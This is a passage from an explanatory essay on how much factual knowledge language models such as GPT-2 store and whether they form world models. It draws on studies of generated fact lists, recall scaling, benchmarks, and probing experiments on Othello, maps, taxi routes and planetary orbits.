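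Many of these were invented. Hu and colleagues searched the web for each of 200 randomly sampled triples and had another language model compare the triple with the search results. It classified 22.5% as true, 57.5% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 19% as false. Some categories were mostly invented. GPT-4o-mini kept producing new United States Coast Guard ships by attaching wrong numbers to real names, and for 86% of these ships the search results gave no evidence that they existed.

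The total also depends on the prompt, in which Hu and colleagues suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and "like 5 or 10" for less popular ones. The list lengths clustered around these numbers, with 651,000 subjects getting ten triples and 86,000 getting fifty. If the prompt had suggested 20 facts for less popular subjects, Hu and colleagues would probably have collected far more triples, but it is hard to say how many would have been true.

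A second list came from GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, and cost $14,000. It contains 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects, including 1.2 million people. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found in *Mining the Mind* that about 75% of the triples were accurate. Most of the triples sampled from GPT-4o-mini's list were neither confirmed nor contradicted, so the higher figure doesn't mean that accuracy more than tripled.

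They also examined 50 triples that they couldn't verify. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the subject. One names William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of a congressional district in Ohio. Another nine had a faulty subject, such as a British army officer who never existed, and in the remaining nine the relation made no sense.

The list is inconsistent as well. If one person is another's spouse or sibling, the reverse must also be true, but the list contains both statements for only 16% of its spouse triples and 23% of its sibling triples. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses, it named the right person 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time and otherwise named someone else. At least 2% of the subjects are duplicates under another name, which explains some of the gaps.

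Such a list could contain more or fewer facts than the model stores, because it includes things the model made up and leaves out facts the model could have produced under another prompt. The method also requires a model that follows instructions, so it wouldn't work on GPT-2.

We can still compare it with the estimates of capacity. GPT-4o-mini may have about 8 billion weights, though OpenAI has not published the number. That would be 76 weights for each triple, counting both true and false ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a fact contained about 8 bits of information on average, so storing it took about four weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a third estimate, that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights to memorise every fact in Wikidata if it were trained on them 100 times. That is roughly 600 weights for each of Wikidata's approximately 1.6 billion statements.

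At these three rates, GPT-2 XL would hold about 390 million, 20 million or 2.5 million facts. None of the rates is reliable for GPT-2. The lowest total comes from a study of real-world facts, and the highest from a model trained 1,000 times on biographies of invented people, so I expect GPT-2 to be much closer to the bottom of this range, or below it.

### Larger models and better-known topics

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how recall depends on the size of a model and on how much has been written about a topic. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then had an automatic system check whether the references existed and were correct. Multiplying this result by a score for relevance gave a quality between 0 and 1. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the following formula fitted best:

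$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\,\log_{10} P + 0.46\,\log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*P* is the number of weights in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic in a catalogue called OpenAlex. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. These are the values the formula gives for the best-known topic in the study and for one of the most obscure:

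| Weights | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The first row is for a model the size of GPT-2 XL, but GPT-2 would probably do worse, because Smith and colleagues tested only much newer models. According to the formula, a model needs about twice as many weights to do equally well on a topic with a tenth as many works.

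The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality between models and topics, while size alone explains 42%. Models of the same size can differ by as much as 0.23, presumably because they were trained differently. Within a single family of models, size explains 74–94% of the variation in average quality, although two of the four families had only three models each.

The smallest models hardly recalled anything. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the checker could verify only 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Larger models could recall less well-known papers. The papers that an 8-billion-weight Llama recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

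Smith and colleagues attribute the pattern to interference. A model has to store more things than it has separate directions in its hidden states, so the representations of those things overlap and interfere with one another. A topic that appears often in training leaves a stronger signal, and a larger model has more directions and so less overlap. They acknowledge that their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others. One alternative is that the models have stored many of the obscure references but can't recall them. In another study, the strongest models encoded 95–98% of facts from Wikipedia but recalled far fewer.

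The study is also limited to references, and it uses the number of works in a catalogue as an indirect measure of what was in the training text. Applying the formula to much larger models is risky. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are more than 20 times the size of the largest model they tested.

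Ghosh and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. As their list moved further from Vannevar Bush, fewer of the subjects appeared in Wikidata, but the triples about them were no less accurate. This is probably because GPT-4.1 could output any facts about an obscure subject, and as few as it liked, while the models in the other study had to produce ten references however little they had learned.

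### How the strongest models score now

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of the main closed-book tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version as 3,000 open questions, which each model answers once. They cover business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. In the results published as *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined to answer the other 9% or got them only partly right.

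Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 it is more than half. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rate, 4%, so when they don't answer correctly they nearly always decline or give a partial answer. LFM3-1.7B is next, at 8%. Its name suggests that it has 1.7 billion weights, only slightly more than GPT-2 XL. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't show that a model knows much, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

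Model size still seems to matter more for facts than for reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 matched the earlier Claude Fable 5 on a difficult science exam but had less factual knowledge, a gap the company says it expected from the models' size classes.

Scores on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions, can depend heavily on whether a model is willing to guess. Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, when given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction telling models to treat the questions as a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%, and Epoch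 AI withdrew its earlier scores. The new scores are better for comparing how much models can recall, but they include more lucky guesses and no longer show whether a model can tell when it doesn't know.

Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified with GPT-2's 4.1% on Natural Questions would be misleading. Natural Questions consists of ordinary Google searches, while SimpleQA Verified draws on questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. GPT-2 would probably get almost none of those harder questions right. A fair test of GPT-2 would also have to include example questions and answers in the prompt, as Radford and colleagues did.

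## Do many correct facts add up to a picture of the world?

GPT-2 XL may hold millions of facts and still have no picture of the world they describe. Someone with such a picture can combine facts and apply them to situations nobody has described. If there are two trophies on a table and someone adds another, we know there are three, although we have never read about that table.

### Trophies and cookies

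In 2020, the scientist Gary Marcus argued in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* that GPT-2 lacks this ability. Some of its output impressed Marcus. For example, it continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and it also chose suitable languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. But it did badly on other prompts:

| Prompt, in brief | GPT-2's continuation |
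|---|---|
| Two trophies are on a table and I add another, so the total is | Five |
| I put one cookie on each of four plates, so the total is | 24 |
| A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, so A is bigger than | B |
| Everyone in Springfield loves Susan, and Peter lives there, so | Peter didn't know until tonight that Susan was a ghost |
| I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent | Creole |
| A man is from Delphi, in Greece, so he most likely speaks | Greek, Latin or Coptic Arabic, in three attempts |

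GPT-2 scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019. In the essay, Marcus concluded that "prediction does not equal understanding", and that GPT-2 can predict what kind of word comes next, such as a number or a language, but doesn't keep track of what has happened.

Some of the items are unfair tests of a program that continues text. Marcus also counted it as a failure when GPT-2 wrote that someone from Cleveland spoke fluent Spanish. But people from Cleveland rarely mention speaking fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible prediction. The ghost could be the start of a story. The trophies and the cookies are harder to excuse, although a prompt with a few worked examples might have helped. Marcus also found that answers varied wildly between attempts, so a single continuation is weak evidence either way.

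GPT-2's defenders replied that it has an abstract understanding, like what people get from reading about a war they didn't fight in. It can define many words, use them in sentences and answer questions about them. One defender asked the largest GPT-2 what "decapitated" meant in a sentence about Indiana Jones. Most of its answers involved cutting something off or killing someone, so its concept of decapitation was roughly right, but it was missing an important part because only one answer mentioned a head.

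The critics answered that a person who can define a word can usually reason with it, whereas GPT-2 often can't. Their example was a sentence that begins by supporting recycling, then says that recycling doesn't help the environment, and ends by opposing it. GPT-2 had evidently linked recycling to the environment, but its training text contained claims both that recycling helps and that it doesn't. It also treated Barack Obama as the current US president after some prompts and Donald Trump after others, because its training text covered both presidencies. A person who noticed this conflict would settle on one of them. By the end, some people on both sides agreed about what GPT-2 could do and disagreed only about whether to call it understanding.

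### What a world model is

We can avoid arguing about the word by asking whether a language model has a world model, an internal state that tracks a situation and supports new inferences about it. In the trophy example, this state could be just the number of trophies on the table. A model that tracked this number would answer "three" however the trophies got there, and could also work out how many are left when someone takes one away.

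Checking for a world model in ordinary text is hard because nobody can write down the full state of the situation a text describes. Researchers have therefore trained models on board games, street maps and planets, where they know the true state at every step.

### A board the model never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only sequences of moves, such as E3 or F4, from 20 million randomly generated legal games. The researchers gave the model no information about the board, the discs or the rules.

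In new games, the move the model gave the highest probability was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. When they tested this copy on games that did begin with C5, its top move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

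They then trained probes to read from the hidden states whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, but a probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a model with random weights, so the probe couldn't have worked out the board from the moves by itself. A follow-up on the same model, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe also works well if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new kinds of probe to several other language models.

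A probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also changed the hidden states. They picked one disc and adjusted the hidden state *x* in small steps until the probe reported that the disc had changed colour:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L\bigl(p(x),\,B'\bigr)}{\partial x}$$

Here *p*(*x*) is the board as the probe reads it, *B*′ is the board with the one disc changed, *L* is the penalty for the difference between them, and α is the step size. They made this change at several layers in a row because otherwise the model partly restored the original board from information in earlier layers.

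If the model used this internal board to choose its moves, it should now have predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board, and it nearly always did. The researchers counted each illegal move it included and each legal move it left out as an error. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position after the change, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions, scored against the altered board. On boards that no legal game could produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned what to do on those boards from similar games, so this is strong evidence that it computes its moves from an internal board.

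### Places, dates and tennis balls

The Othello model learned only about the tiny world of one game. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in Llama-2, a family of ordinary language models from Meta. They gave the models the names of almost 40,000 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the end of its name.

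They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The largest Llama-2 scored 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, which fits the finding that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts about the Space Needle as soon as it has processed the name.

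The map might have come from the probe rather than the model. If the hidden states contained only each place's country, the probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies and put every place near the middle of the right one. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they counted the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. This share rose from 7% to 16% when the probe had seen no places from that country, while random guessing would give 50%. The probes generally put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the exact position. This suggests that the model stores a rough layout, but it might also store larger regions that cross national borders.

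To see whether the model used such information, Gurnee and Tegmark varied the value of a single neuron that responds to dates. This changed the decade that a smaller Llama-2 model predicted for a famous song, a film and a book. They still describe their results only as "basic ingredients" of a world model, since a map doesn't show how a situation changes when something happens in it. GPT-2's map is probably cruder, because larger models did consistently better in their tests, and an earlier study they cite found limited geographical information in models with up to 345 million weights.

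A picture of the world should also include how big things are. In *Is It Smaller Than a Tennis Ball?*, De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022) tested this with Twenty Questions, a game where one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden object. They collected 2,832 questions about 126 common objects and had language models answer them. With four examples in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 got 87.9% right. A GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got only 60.2%, less than the 65% it would have scored by always answering "no".

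The largest GPT-3 got between 81% and 95% right on questions about what objects are made of, what people use them for and similar topics, but only 66% on questions about size and shape. It was right half the time about whether something is smaller than a tennis ball. Its answer about a kettle gave the width of a tennis ball as about six inches, more than twice the real figure, and concluded that the kettle was smaller. It was right every time about whether something is bigger than a bus, probably because the answer is nearly always no.

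Some of these questions are ambiguous, since a DVD is thinner than a tennis ball but wider. But people agreed about as well on size and shape as on the rest, so ambiguity can't explain the whole gap. People seldom write down how big a kettle is, because anyone who has seen one knows. GPT-3 may have lacked the sizes, or it may have stored them but failed to put them on the same scale. De Bruyn and colleagues didn't test GPT-2, but the results of the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 suggest that GPT-2 would have done badly.

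### A good guide with a bad map

The Othello model and GPT-3 both seem to have learned parts of a world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the usual tests can make these worlds seem far more coherent than they are. They illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are almost never full.

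They then trained models with GPT-2's design on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave the starting point and destination, then listed the turns, such as north or east. One set used the shortest routes, another used routes that were shortest once random delays were added, and a third used random walks through the streets. For the last two sets, they analysed a model as large as GPT-2 XL.

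All three models looked very good at first. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. Linear probes also identified the current intersection from the hidden states more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the models treated different routes to the same place alike. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same turns are legal from there on. They called a pair of such routes correctly compressed if every continuation the model accepted after one route was also accepted after the other. To test whether the models distinguished different places, they checked whether the models could identify the sequences of turns that are legal from one place but not from the other.

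| Training examples | Legal next turns | Same place treated as the same | Differences between places found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with random delays | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The street map that best fitted the routes from the random-walk model contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A few random errors couldn't have produced this, because a map drawn from correct routes with the same share of errors added at random looked much more like Manhattan.

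The bad maps also affected how well the models handled detours. The researchers replaced some of the models' turns with legal turns to which the models had assigned low probability, as if a road were closed. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk model's routes were all still valid at 10%.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to two of the Othello models. The one trained on random games passed almost perfectly. Li and colleagues had trained the other on about 110,000 championship games, and it never treated two routes to the same board as equivalent. When 10% of its moves were replaced, only 5% of its games remained legal. Together, the Othello and Manhattan results show that models can learn a coherent world model from sequences but don't always do so, and random examples seem to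 help. Random play reaches strange positions that experts avoid, so a shortcut that works only in ordinary games is less useful. The random games also outnumbered the championship games by more than 100 to one, which could explain some of the difference. But more examples don't always help. The taxi model trained on routes with delays had ten times as many examples as the shortest-route model and did no better.

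Vafa and colleagues prove that, in a world with a limited number of states and fixed rules, a model has recovered all the rules if it identifies exactly the legal next steps after every possible sequence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding, which Marcus called misguided. Sutskever's claim is close to true in the worlds the proof covers. But no real language model predicts perfectly, and being right 99% of the time doesn't mean that a model has recovered 99% of the rules, as the Connect-4 program demonstrates.

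### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well by using a different picture from the one we hoped for. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to other problems:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force depends on the masses of the planet and the sun, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and on the distance *r* between them. *G* is a constant.

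Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. That accuracy doesn't show whether the model had learned something like Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force, because either would give the right positions.

To test whether a model had learned a picture of the world, the researchers fine-tuned it on a few examples of a new task. A few examples never determine the answers to all the other cases, so the model has to fill in the rest from what it has already learned. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples of forces should be enough for it to work out the others. The researchers therefore judged the model by how it generalised, not by how well it could learn the task.

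The researchers gave the model the true forces for 1% of the positions in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of other simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five samples, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

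in which distance plays no part at all. A simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law from the same examples, so the examples contained enough information.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that these values were forces. The models predicted most of the other values poorly. Newton's law surely appeared many times in their training data, so they probably didn't recognise that it applied. However, the test covered only five solar systems and involved no fine-tuning.

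MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, a plain-language account of the research, reports that the models succeeded on the simplest examples but their ability declined quickly as the examples became more complex. In Othello, a model fine-tuned to draw the board often got some discs wrong, but its board still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. It had apparently learned as much about the board as it needed to predict legal moves. This still helped with other tasks. When the researchers trained a model to judge whether black or white had more discs, earlier training on Othello moves raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%.

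### Was the test fair to the model?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem with the published orbit model to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each its own token. At the start of training, the lists of numbers representing neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant intervals, so the model had to learn which positions were close together.

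The model had learned the coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read them from the token lists, R² was 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Newton's law of gravity depends on distance, which the model can't calculate accurately from such poor coordinates.

They gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions in its training examples so that small errors would not build up. With these two changes, the model learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited how far back it could look, it developed internal representations of Newton's force.

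Limiting the model's view of the past works because the next position depends only on the last two and the pull of gravity. Over a short time Δ*t*, it is approximately

$$\vec r(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t-\Delta t) + \vec a\,\Delta t^2$$

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes at the planet's current position. A model that can see the whole orbit can predict the next point by continuing the ellipse. If it sees only the last few positions, it has too little of the curve to do this and needs something like *a* instead.

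This reply shows that the failure wasn't inherent in the GPT design. It doesn't undermine the main point of Vafa and colleagues, because their model still predicted positions almost perfectly without Newton's law, and so did the version that fitted ellipses. The new model also had an easier job, because in the data Liu and colleagues describe, one planet orbits a sun of fixed mass, so the model never has to infer different masses. They also chose the third change because they already knew that Newton's law works from moment to moment. Scientists looking for an unknown law might not know that about it.

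### How Marcus's tests stand now

Marcus's results are still a fair description of GPT-2, but his examples no longer show a limit of the best models. As of 2026, AI models have solved major open problems in mathematics, which takes long chains of reasoning about things no one had worked out in writing before. Models that can do this can also handle Marcus's examples, such as adding one trophy to two or working out that A is bigger than C.

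The essay's broader forecast has also turned out badly. Marcus called GPT-2 a sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches, and saw its failures as evidence against the view that a system can learn to reason from experience with hardly any built-in knowledge. The models that now solve open problems still first learn to predict text, and their developers didn't build in a grammar or a theory of objects. By the same reasoning, their successes must be evidence for that view. But they don't show that prediction alone is enough, because developers also train these models with rewards for right answers and let them write out long chains of reasoning.

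A model can solve every problem it is given and still have an inconsistent picture of the situation. GPT-4 solved every logic puzzle that Vafa and colleagues gave it about how three people were seated. But when two different lists of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it contradicted itself in 79% of cases, accepting some further clue after one list and rejecting the same clue after the other. GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026, which might do much better on this test.

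Mathematical proofs are especially poor evidence about internal states, because a correct proof is correct however the model found it. A model that writes out its reasoning also may not need a stable record of a situation in its hidden states, because it can write "there are now three trophies" and read that again later. To test whether it has such a record, researchers could use the method Li and colleagues used with Othello. They would change the number of trophies in the hidden states, leave the text alone, and see whether the model's later answers changed to match.
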